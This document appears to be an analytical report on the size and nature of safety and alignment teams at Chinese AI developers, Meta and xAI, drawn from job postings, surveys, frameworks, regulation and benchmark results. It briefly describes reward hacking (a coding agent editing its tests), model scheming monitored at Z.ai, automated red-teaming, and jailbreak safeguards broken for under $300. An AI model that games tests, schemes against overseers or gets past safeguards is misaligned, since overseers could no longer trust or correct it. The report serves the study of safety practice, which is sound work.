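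Colville gives several reasons for caution. The group generally met only a few people at each company, who were trying to look good. A Chinese newspaper quoted an anonymous source who called the trip "a good opportunity to spread the influence" of Chinese models overseas. Some meetings took place in formal conference rooms, where it was difficult to ask awkward questions about regulation. Colville heard that the regulator was taking a fairly relaxed approach for the time being, but only from one late-night conversation. Other members of the group have published accounts, but these come from the same trip and many of the same meetings, so they provide little independent confirmation. Colville does not say how many safety staff any company has.

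### What an English search misses

Logogram calls it silly to assume, as people who read no Chinese sometimes do, that nobody in China discusses the risks of AI. Most of the talks and interviews it cites are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and nobody had promoted them abroad.

English sources are likely to give a reasonable picture of published alignment research at Chinese developers but a poor one of content safety and company organisation. Chinese alignment researchers usually publish in English, so a search for papers will find most of what they have released. Job advertisements, team announcements and government notices are usually in Chinese, and CAICT used the messaging service WeChat to announce the first results of its safety benchmark. English translations can also take a long time. CSET's translation of the national standard, which includes a rule on monitoring staff, is dated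 28 May 2026, almost seven months after the standard came into force. Before then, someone who searched only in English could have read CSET's translation of an earlier draft, but not the rules that companies had to follow.

English-speaking readers also depend heavily on Concordia AI, which compiles the main database of papers, writes the regular surveys and publishes a newsletter summarising new rules. It belongs to TC260's AI safety working group and has worked with CAICT. These connections give it good access but could also discourage it from criticising Chinese companies or regulators. Readers can check some of its reporting against company filings. Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish documents for their stock market listings, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described these documents in February 2026 as a new way to see how major Chinese developers talk about safety.

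Failing to find a safety team through an English search is weaker evidence that a company has none than failing to find one through a Chinese search. The Chinese search takes far more work, because searching for 安全 also returns the company's cybersecurity engineers and content reviewers, and someone has to read each job description to tell them apart from safety staff.

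## What is known about safety teams at each Chinese developer?

Two of the six Chinese developers have publicly disclosed a figure related to safety staffing. Z.ai told a survey in 2026 that its Safety Center had "10+" technical staff, and ByteDance announced in October 2026 that it wanted to hire ten researchers for a new alignment department. The figures are not comparable, because Z.ai's staff protect its current products and ByteDance's ten were vacancies. The evidence on Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax is thinner and mostly indirect, coming from job advertisements, a share prospectus, remarks to visitors, and safety measures, which imply that someone worked on them.

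### ByteDance

On 13 October 2026 The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, reported on an internal email announcing a new department in ByteDance's Seed division, Model-Alignment & Preparedness. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed advertised the department's ten posts on its official WeChat account the next day. The leaked email and Seed's public confirmation make this the best-documented safety team at any of the six companies.

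None of this coverage gives the department's size. Members of the existing Responsible AI team and some employees from the Chat team are moving into it. That wording implies at least two people from each team, so the department would have at least 14 once Seed fills the ten posts. The real figure is probably higher, because by 2024 ByteDance's Responsible AI team had published enough for Concordia AI to list it among China's key research groups on frontier safety.

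Some of these people will not be in China. Seed advertised the posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and the ByteDance researchers who had published on unlearning were already in the United States. ByteDance's total alignment headcount could therefore be much larger than its alignment headcount in China.

凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) sets out the department's three lines of work:

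- Staff will write rules for how Seed's models should behave and build tests that measure whether the models follow them.
- They will develop safety and alignment training for every stage of a model's development, from pretraining, when it learns from a huge body of text, to reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards. They will also set models to attack and defend against each other automatically. In a typical version of this method, one model writes prompts meant to make a second model misbehave, and the developer trains the second model on the prompts that worked.
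- They will prepare for risks that nobody has foreseen, with training that carries over to new situations and systems that detect unexpected behaviour, block it and trace its cause.

Most of this is alignment work. The email also made the department responsible for keeping AI agents within human intentions and authorised limits, and for addressing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is frontier safety work. None of the reports mentions models that deceive their developers. The monitoring work could cover deception, or only agents that go too far while trying to finish a task.

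The Paper called ByteDance's Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a safety and alignment department, and Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* repeated the claim. 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*, also cites The Paper as reporting that Chinese companies had mostly handled their model teams' safety and alignment work through company-wide safety and compliance systems. If that is right, an outsider looking for an alignment team at a Chinese developer before October 2026 would usually have found none, even where people were doing some of the work. It also suggests that companies treated alignment largely as a compliance task, which would have favoured content safety.

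ByteDance benefits from being called the first to have a safety department, but whether it was depends on the definition. Z.ai already had its Safety Center, which works on product safety. Seed's claim is stronger if "such a department" means one that covers alignment and severe risks.

AsiaOne reports that Seed promised the team computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. 凤凰网 reports a looser promise in Chinese, of "resources and support" that match frontier model research. Computing capacity affects how much a small team can do, since alignment experiments often involve training or running large models many times. Outsiders cannot check whether Seed keeps the promise, but they may soon see some results, because Seed also said it would seek independent testing and work with universities. Any joint papers would name some of the department's staff.

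Seed justified the investment commercially, describing safety and alignment as core capabilities that determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale. Zuckerberg had described them similarly at Meta a month earlier. A team with that purpose has a good chance of surviving a budget cut, and it has a reason to concentrate on failures that customers notice.

### A ByteDance department with a misleading name

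In early June 2026, about four months before the alignment department appeared, ByteDance began forming a much larger unit with "safety" in its name. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the top level of the company, alongside Seed and Douyin. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to run platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, so readers might assume that the unit does trust and safety work.

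ByteDance's AI data and safety department mostly supplies data. 华尔街见闻's *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」*, a reprint of a report by the Chinese business site 36Kr, describes its core job as providing data for all of ByteDance's models. Staff set data standards, buy, generate and clean data, and check its quality. One of the teams that ByteDance merged into the department had about 100 people, and its work included safety compliance, product management, data engineering, purchasing and quality control. The department's Chinese name uses 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", so "AI data and security" would be an equally good translation.

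36Kr says the department also absorbed several other data teams, but gives no total. ByteDance did not reply to its questions before publication. 36Kr also reports that more than 1,000 people evaluate data for a single ByteDance video model, Seedance, which indicates the scale of the company's data work. Counting the whole department as safety staff could overstate ByteDance's alignment headcount by a factor of ten or more.

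### Z.ai

Z.ai's figure comes from a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent to AI developers. The answers are in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute asked each company to describe any teams that focus primarily on technical AI safety research and to estimate their full-time technical staff, counting each person once.

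Z.ai named one team, the Safety Center, and gave its size as "10+". It described the team's scope as immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an "online safety controller". Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and safety classifiers are smaller programs that flag dangerous requests or answers. Z.ai did not explain the controller, which is presumably software that monitors or blocks live conversations.

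The institute's examples of safety research included interpretability, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) and tests of alignment. It also asked companies to distinguish product safety from forward-looking research. Z.ai mentioned only product safety. Listing an alignment research team would have made the company look better, so the omission is fairly strong evidence that Z.ai had no dedicated alignment team in mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about safety staff embedded in other teams, because the question covered only teams whose main focus was safety.

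Z.ai's "10+" could mean 11 or 30, though a company with 30 people on safety would probably have written "30". The institute uses the answers to grade companies, so Z.ai had no reason to understate the figure and some reason to count borderline cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose safety work gets far more attention outside China, described their safety teams but gave no numbers.

The figure for Z.ai is at least three times the Washington Post's count for xAI, but xAI's team concentrated on major harms, while Z.ai's staff also deal with everyday misuse. A fair comparison would also count the people who built Grok's filters.

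Some of the Safety Center's time may go to emergencies. Z.ai told the institute that it had a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs. If the Safety Center had ten people and filled the roster alone, fewer than six would be left for everything else. The roster would take less of the center's time if staff were on call from home or engineers from other teams took shifts, which seems more likely at a company like Z.ai.

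Z.ai also said that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) controllable, safe and beneficial, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many uncertainties remained. A policy officer, a founder or a research group could have written the plan. It is weak evidence of alignment work because nobody outside the company has read it.

Z.ai was the only Chinese frontier company to sign the safety commitments that developers made around the 2024 Seoul AI summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Two years later it told the Future of Life Institute that it had not yet published an official safety framework, so its signature isn't good evidence that it hired people to write one.

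The other five companies' absence from the Seoul list is even weaker evidence. The drafters of the commitments approached Chinese companies shortly before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment cautions that the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

In September 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model. In a staged release, a developer usually gives a limited group access first and widens it later, which leaves time to find dangerous uses. This takes frontier safety judgement, because someone has to decide who gets access and what would justify a delay. At Z.ai, the Safety Center, company executives or both could have made those decisions.

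Z.ai's business model also affects what its safety staff can do. It earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own infrastructure. When a bank or state-owned company hosts the model on its own servers, Z.ai is often less able to monitor conversations, so more of the protection has to be in the model or in software supplied with it. This may explain why the Safety Center's list includes classifiers and jailbreak prevention.

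### What 1,604 job advertisements can reveal

The revenue figure appears in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), the broadest study of hiring at the six companies. Wu, Denain and Ho collected job advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. They used the job requirements to infer each company's strategy, such as which chips it uses or whether it sells mainly to businesses. Their data on locations and experience are from 23 June 2026.

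A table in the appendix shows which companies had job advertisements in each of eight areas of work: coding, role-play and companion apps, robotics, AI for science, cars, image and video generation, voice, and hardware. Alibaba had them in all eight, and DeepSeek only in coding and role-play. The table has no row for safety or alignment.

The table has no row for safety, but this does not show that the six companies advertised no safety jobs. The table also has no row for chip optimisation, data centres or sales, yet the article discusses advertisements for all of them. Wu and colleagues chose eight product and research areas that distinguish one company from another, and they do not say that they searched for safety jobs. They mention AI safety only in a remark about Anthropic.

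Searching the same advertisements for safety jobs would be informative for some of the companies but not for DeepSeek, which had only 47 postings. If 2% of a company's advertisements were for safety jobs, the chance of finding none among 47 would be about 39% (0.98^47), so finding none would prove little. The other five companies averaged 311 postings each. At the same 2% rate, the chance of finding none among 311 would be only about 1 in 500.

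The calculation treats each advertisement as an independent draw, but safety jobs often come in batches, as ByteDance's ten did, and a company may go for months without advertising any. An empty search is therefore more likely than calculated, even at a company that takes safety seriously. The study also could not include the ByteDance batch, which came almost four months after the June data.

Chinese companies' preference for beginners makes their safety staff harder to find by other methods. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 in the United States, when postings that state no requirement are counted as zero. A recent graduate hired to test a model's refusals is unlikely to have published much or to have a public profile that mentions safety. Estimates based on profiles and published work, such as McAleese's,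 would probably miss many such people.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's advertisements and its safety work reflect different priorities. In June 2026 the company said it hoped every department would grow to twice its size or more, so that DeepSeek could be a "driving force" behind AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). It wanted engineers and product managers, among others (Hale, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*, 2026), and was looking for both newcomers and established experts (Xu, *DeepSeek on hiring spree*, 2026).

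DeepSeek's hiring plan would double its safety department, if it has one. Otherwise, the plan would help safety only if some of the new engineers worked on it. Press coverage of the hiring drive began two days after the date of Epoch AI's data, so the 47 postings may not include all of the new jobs.

In its next round of hiring, on 8 September, DeepSeek opened about 150 positions for engineers with two to ten years' experience. All were in engineering and none in AI research, according to Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*. That rules out alignment researchers in this round, but not in earlier or later ones.

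Some of the engineers will still build things that safety work depends on. One group will develop the computing systems that AI agents run on. Cui Tianyi, who heads DeepSeek's Harness team, listed evaluation tasks and agent environments among the things that become harder to manage as they grow. Researchers run agents in closed environments of this kind to test whether the agents will break out of their limits. The same environments are also used to train agents to write better code, which is probably the main reason for the hiring.

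There is better evidence that somebody at DeepSeek does alignment work. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 discussed how the company reduces reward hacking by its agents. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to edit the tests.

This is alignment work, but it also has a commercial use, because a coding agent that cheats on its tests is a poor product. The people who do it could therefore be ordinary members of the training team who don't think of themselves as safety researchers. If so, DeepSeek could have several people doing alignment work part of the time and no dedicated alignment staff.

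The best figure for DeepSeek's safety staff is nearly three years old. In early 2024, Yu mentioned a group of twenty people who wrote tests. DeepSeek did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's survey, which could have provided a newer figure.

### Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba as having a "two-layered safety strategy" in which one layer is the team that develops the Qwen models and the other is Alibaba's security team. The institute gives no headcount for either team. Unlike Z.ai, Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so the description is based on other evidence.

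In an arrangement like this, the model team typically trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the security team handles filters, monitoring and attacks on the finished service. The Qwen staff would be embedded and the security staff dedicated, but the security staff would serve a company that also runs online shops and a cloud business. Neither group's total size would be a good estimate of Alibaba's AI safety headcount, because the first would include everyone who builds Qwen and the second would include people who fight fraud.

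There is some sign of alignment work in the model layer. The institute credits Alibaba with disclosing "misalignment propensity", a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, more openly than its peers do. Somebody must have measured this tendency, but a few engineers running existing tests could have done it.

In January 2025, a team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published research on supervising stronger models, probably the clearest example of alignment research from Alibaba. DAMO Academy is a separate research arm from Qwen, so a search limited to Qwen would have missed this work.

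### Moonshot

Moonshot's technicians told foreign visitors in spring 2026 that safety research was "overrated". By the end of October, Concordia AI was reporting curbs on the use of Kimi, Moonshot's model, for cyber offence. Such curbs are frontier safety work, but they do not require a frontier safety team, since engineers can often train a model to refuse a category of request or place a filter in front of it.

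The two reports are compatible, because the technicians were talking about the dangers of superintelligence, and a company can dismiss those while taking hacking seriously. The technicians said Moonshot had too little computing power for the question to arise, but that may soon change. Wu and colleagues found that Moonshot was advertising for people to procure cloud computing and data centres, and for someone to coordinate the two. If lack of computing power is the real obstacle, interest in alignment should grow as the data centres open. If Moonshot still has no alignment staff by then, the technicians' explanation was probably incomplete.

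### MiniMax

MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, with an average age of 29, and nearly 74% of them worked in research and development, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The figures come from a securities filing, the prospectus that MiniMax published in December 2025 for its application to list in Hong Kong.

The research share comes to about 285 people, which leaves around 100 for everything else. An alignment researcher would normally be in the first group, but a content reviewer might be in either, so the percentage can't show how many people worked on safety. It does limit the plausible number. A ten-person Safety Center like Z.ai's would have been 2.6% of the whole company.

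MiniMax's products create an unusual amount of safety work for a company of its size. Wu and colleagues note that about 70% of its revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumer apps, including the companion app Talkie. People who talk to a companion app may be lonely, underage or thinking about suicide, and China's 2026 rules require companies to respond in such cases. Overseas customers provided 73% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, so it must also follow the laws of many other countries. This work requires trust and safety staff, lawyers and people who test what the apps' characters will say.

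Very little of it requires alignment researchers. MiniMax could also contract out much of the reviewing, and its 385 employees would not include those reviewers. The total is also out of date, since the company had 16 open positions in San Francisco alone by June 2026.

### The six companies compared

The confidence ratings in the table below are about whether the safety work exists. Only Z.ai and ByteDance have given figures that could be used to estimate the size of a current team.

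| Company | Evidence found | Kind of safety work | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Internal email and public recruitment notice for a department with ten vacancies | Alignment and frontier safety | High that the department exists, low on its size |
| Z.ai | Company's own survey answer, 10+ technical staff in a Safety Center | Product safety | Fairly high for the team, low for any dedicated alignment staff |
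| Alibaba | Safety work in the Qwen team and the company's security team, and a DAMO Academy paper | Product safety and security, with some alignment research | Moderate for each kind of work |
| DeepSeek | Measures against reward hacking, and a twenty-person test-writing group in early 2024 | Alignment, probably embedded, and content safety | Moderate for the work, low for a dedicated alignment team |
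| Moonshot | Curbs on cyber offence in Kimi, and technicians' remarks to visitors | Frontier safety, probably embedded | Moderate for some safeguards, low for any team |
| MiniMax | Staff total of 385, consumer companion apps and legal duties | Content safety, and trust and safety | Fairly high that someone does this work, very low for alignment |

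## Do published safety work and outside ratings match the staffing reports?

Companies that keep their staff numbers private still publish safety documents, papers and test results, and outsiders grade the companies. If the staffing evidence is roughly right, Meta should do better on these measures than xAI and most of the Chinese developers. It does on most of them, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the graders had already taken safety teams into account, and because xAI's safeguards improved in 2026 without any public sign of who was working on them.

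### Who is in charge, according to the frameworks

Meta announced a new version of its safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. The chief AI officer oversees all testing and safeguards. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments, prepares the reports that Meta publishes with its models, and reports on risks from Meta's own use of the models.

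Meta also promises that its chief AI officer will ensure the director has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". The company gives no headcount or budget, and the chief AI officer, who decides what is enough, also runs the division that builds the models. Under one passage, either official can approve a release, but under another, the chief AI officer must approve it, so it is unclear whether the director could block a model that the chief AI officer wanted to release.

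The promise to publish a safety report with each major release is better evidence of a working team, because people have to run the tests and write up the results. Meta issued three such reports between April and July 2026. But a more detailed framework can also commit a company to less. The Future of Life Institute points out that Meta's earlier framework required it to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold. The new one replaces "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations".

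xAI (2025) dated its framework 30 December 2025, the month in which three of its senior safety staff announced that they were leaving. It states near the beginning that the framework complies with California's law on frontier AI. Its account of who does the work is very short. The company designates "risk owners", who reduce the risks assigned to them, audit whether xAI follows the framework and watch for serious incidents. There are no names, job titles, teams or budgets, so a risk owner could be a full-time safety researcher or a product engineer with an extra duty.

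The release thresholds are more specific. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI (2026) issued another version, effective 30 June 2026, so the December document covers only the first half of 2026.

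DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published frameworks of their own when the institute collected its evidence. They had signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024, which calls for each company to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and security and to set up specialised teams. One criterion in a voluntary Chinese risk management standard is whether senior leaders provide sufficient resources and assign responsibilities. Some developers may have unpublished frameworks, since one team told foreign visitors in spring 2026 that it had written its own.

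| Company | Document | Who is responsible | Resources promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Own framework, April 2026 | Chief AI officer, Director of Alignment and Risk | "Sufficient" people, money and computing power |
| xAI | Own framework, December 2025 (new version June 2026) | Unnamed "risk owners" | None in the December version |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Shared industry pledge | A leader whom each company designates | Specialised teams of unstated size |

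### What California and the EU require

xAI's framework refers to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyber attack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The last of these is close to what alignment researchers try to prevent.

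According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. Employees can report catastrophic dangers anonymously through an internal channel, and the company must update them monthly on its investigation.

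New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar governance provisions, and the Illinois act adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. None of the governance provisions in the institute's summary sets a minimum number of safety staff or requires a company to disclose how many it has. A developer with two safety researchers could comply by accurately describing their work.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers resources in more detail. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must define who at every level of the company is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks, and give those people "appropriate human, financial and computational resources" and access to information. The code also calls for a member of management to support the work, an assurance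 role such as a head of internal audit, and a board committee or independent body to oversee the work.

"Appropriate" still leaves the number of staff to the company's judgement. But signatories must keep records of their evaluations, safeguards and main risk decisions for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The Office could therefore learn much more than the public about who did the work.

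Meta's promise of "human, financial, and computational resources" matches the European code almost word for word. Meta probably drafted it with the code in mind, so it is weak evidence of how many people the company employs. It is better evidence of what regulators expect a framework to contain.

### How the AI Safety Index grades them

The most thorough outside rating is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the source of Z.ai's figure of "10+" safety staff. The summer 2026 edition, which the institute's website still featured in early December, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

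The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, most of them university professors, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across all six.

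| Company | Staffing evidence | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least three named people, probably more | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | "10+" technical staff, on product safety | D- (0.88) | D- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba | Two teams of unknown size | D- (0.87) | D- | F | 4 |
| xAI | Two or three for most of 2025 | F (0.65) | D | F | 0 |
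| DeepSeek | No current figure | F (0.47) | F | F | 0 |

For comparison, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The French developer Mistral came last with 0.33. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax are not in the index.

The ranking broadly fits the staffing evidence, but much of the ranking has little to do with staffing. Reviewers failed xAI on current harms largely because people had used Grok to make sexualised images, including images of minors. Z.ai and Alibaba both earned a C- on current harms, and Alibaba did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected. Both companies failed risk assessment because they had published almost nothing that reviewers could assess.

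Where reviewers did consider staffing, they used the same kind of evidence as anyone else. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher marks for safety frameworks because both had dedicated safety teams, although neither had a framework. The index recommends that xAI build "a substantial safety team" because there was no evidence of a meaningful one. The grades are therefore not an independent check on the staffing reports, since a low score for xAI partly repeats the finding that few people worked on safety there.

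xAI's grade for its framework has a further problem. The institute gave reviewers the version from August 2025, although the company had replaced it that December. The index notes that xAI mentions no audits, for example, whereas the December version assigns periodic audits to the risk owners. This would probably not have changed the grade much. The reviewers' main criticism was that nobody had clear authority to decide on a release, and the December version doesn't fix that.

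Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one. The people who would have filled it in may have left, or the company may have lost interest in taking part. Only Z.ai gave a headcount for its safety team. The index has no answer from Google DeepMind to the question about teams, so a missing figure is poor evidence of a small team.

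More surprisingly, Z.ai said it had formal rules for managing the risk of scheming when its own staff use its models. Scheming is when a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The company also said it logged all internal use and analysed it for unexpected actions by the AI. These safeguards are close to alignment work, yet the only safety team Z.ai listed works on product safety. Either that team has a wider remit than its description suggests or engineers elsewhere do the monitoring. The institute took the answers on trust because it had no way to verify them.

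### What the paper counts measure

The institute also counts each company's papers on technical safety. It includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as interpretability, ways to supervise very capable models and tests for dangerous abilities. It excludes model cards, papers on hallucinations and research aimed at making models more capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the original list up to July 2025. The institute extended it to 31 May 2026 and added xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies.

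Since 2023 Anthropic has published 46 such papers, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. Meta has nine and Alibaba four. xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai have none.

McAleese estimated that the four American and British companies had 90 technical safety researchers in 2025, and the index lists 39 papers from them that year, or about 0.43 per researcher. At this rough rate, a team of three would publish an average of 1.3 papers a year. If papers appear independently, the team would have about a 27% chance of publishing none in a given year (e^-1.3). xAI's lack of papers would therefore be unsurprising for a team of two or three, but it is also what we would expect if the company had no safety team.

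A team of ten would be expected to publish about four papers a year, with only about a 1% chance of publishing none. Z.ai has at least ten safety staff and no papers on the list. This is easy to explain if they mainly build filters and block jailbreaks, since the calculation works only for people whose job includes publishing research. The calculation is also slightly circular, because McAleese used published work to estimate team sizes.

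Of Meta's nine papers, five are from 2024, one is from 2025 and three are from the first five months of 2026. The dip coincides with the reorganisation and layoffs of 2025, and the recovery with the new safety team, but a difference of a couple of papers would remove the pattern. The counting rule may also exclude most of the new team's work, because the institute would probably treat the team's long reports on the Muse models as model cards. The list has no Meta paper from 2023, although the company's researchers released their first CyberSecEval paper that December.

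The rule is even harder on companies that put their safety research inside reports on new models. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking may be an example. If its engineers describe that work only in a model's technical report, the company will keep scoring zero no matter how many of them work on the problem.

### Grok's safeguards improved while staffing stayed undisclosed

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish with a new model, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The company said it had tested the model internally. Its safety team then had two or three members.

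A year later, xAI was publishing much more. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on cyber safeguards, biological and chemical risks, and "R&D enablement", meaning how much the model can help with AI research. The index's reviewers, who considered evidence only up to early June, had called the lack of data on AI research one of the "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* also covers AI research and cyber safeguards.

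In early tests of the newer models, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Safeguards that are easy to break don't show that a company has few safety staff, since Google DeepMind probably had about ten times as many safety researchers as xAI.

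Grok 4.6 did better in a different test. xAI reported that, in a study by the biology software company LatchBio, it was the best model at refusing hazardous biology requests while still completing routine work, and the only one to score above 50% on both. Some of the hazardous requests were disguised as legitimate research.

LatchBio found that nearly all of the refusals came from the model itself, whereas the other models it analysed relied mostly on separate moderation systems. A company can add a moderation system after training and have a separate safety team maintain it. Refusals by the model itself come from training, so any staff who worked on them probably worked within the post-training group and would not appear on a list of safety staff.

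It is also possible that nobody at xAI worked on these refusals full time. LatchBio describes the refusals as based on reasoning, because the model has to work out what a biology task is really for. A model that reasons better in general may get better at this too. xAI wrote in its December framework that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without safety-specific training data. The claim is convenient for a company with a small safety team, but it isn't unreasonable.

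SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026 and said the model had set records on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench, which tests whether a model blocks malicious cyber requests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). SpaceX did not say how many people had built the safeguards. xAI had been recruiting safety staff since early in the year, so new employees may be responsible for the results. The company may also have trained the model on requests like those in the two benchmarks, in which case the gains might not carry over to other kinds of misuse.

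The records are evidence that someone at the company, or working for it, put real effort into preventing misuse. They don't show whether the company has alignment staff, because both benchmarks test what a model does when a person asks for something dangerous, not whether Grok would deceive its developers or resist correction.

### Why output and staff numbers diverge

A small team can run many safety tests by reusing existing tools. xAI's December framework lists public benchmarks for virology, weapons knowledge, laboratory protocols, hacking and honesty, as well as a test for flattery that Anthropic introduced. One engineer could probably run all of them on a new model within days. Uplift studies with volunteers take far more work, and the index's reviewers found that none of the nine companies had done one for its flagship model.

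Outside specialists also do work that appears under a company's name. xAI built its own set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Experts at SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST, the think tank RAND and the engineering biology consortium EBRC helped xAI choose which steps in making a weapon its filters should block. A count of xAI's staff would leave these people out, just as any company's staff count would leave out contractors it pays to attack its models or write test questions.

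A compliance document can stay in use after the people who wrote it have left. In the December framework, a sentence about one biology benchmark is interrupted by a stray footnote and page number, apparently pasted from an earlier version. Norman Mu's team had produced xAI's first framework before he left that month. If much of his team's text survived, the document is better evidence of who worked at xAI in 2025 than of who worked there in 2026. California requires a yearly review, which a lawyer and one engineer could do using the existing text.

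Unpublished work, by contrast, makes a company look as though it has fewer safety staff than it does. Z.ai's monitoring of internal use, for example, became known only because of a survey question. Former Meta employees may also be reluctant to supply missing information, since the index's reviewers criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

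## Does it matter whether safety staff form a separate team?

Meta and xAI have both argued that they don't need a separate safety team. When Meta broke up its Responsible AI group in 2023, it promised that the staff would continue the work inside product groups. Elon Musk made a stronger version of this argument in February 2026, after former xAI employees had told The Verge that safety was dead at the company. If they are right, a low count of dedicated staff is little cause for worry. NASA's history offers a way to test the argument, because the agency organised its safety staff in several ways over four decades and investigators examined the results after fatal accidents.

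### What Musk claimed

Musk wrote in a reply on X that safety is everyone's job at xAI and "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla makes the safest car and SpaceX has the safest rocket, both without a safety team. He was replying to the blogger thezvi, who had posted quotations from The Verge's article without comment and who reproduces the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

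Musk's reply led thezvi to ask whether the team xAI used to have was a fake department. Musk didn't say, nor did he address the former employees' claim that engineers sent their work straight to users.

### Tesla and SpaceX do have safety teams

Both companies advertise for people to join their safety teams. Tesla has sought a senior engineer for its Product Safety Engineering group, which covers cars, energy products and robots. The engineer would work on functional safety, which means making sure that a fault in a machine's electronics or software doesn't hurt anyone, and would "build and lead a small team" of specialists. Tesla has also advertised for a *Sr. Passive Safety Test Engineer* to join another team, which crashes cars in Austin to see how well they protect the people inside.

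SpaceX needs a safety organisation to launch rockets commercially. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *System safety program*, a licensed operator must appoint a safety official with direct access to the mission director, who gives final approval for a launch. The official may examine every part of the company's ground and flight safety work and must be able to monitor compliance independently. The mission director must make sure that all of the official's concerns are addressed. Licence applicants must describe this organisation to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also sends its own safety inspectors. FAA's *Elevating Safety for Rocket Launches and Reentries* follows one of the agency's 25 inspectors through the countdown of a SpaceX Falcon 9.

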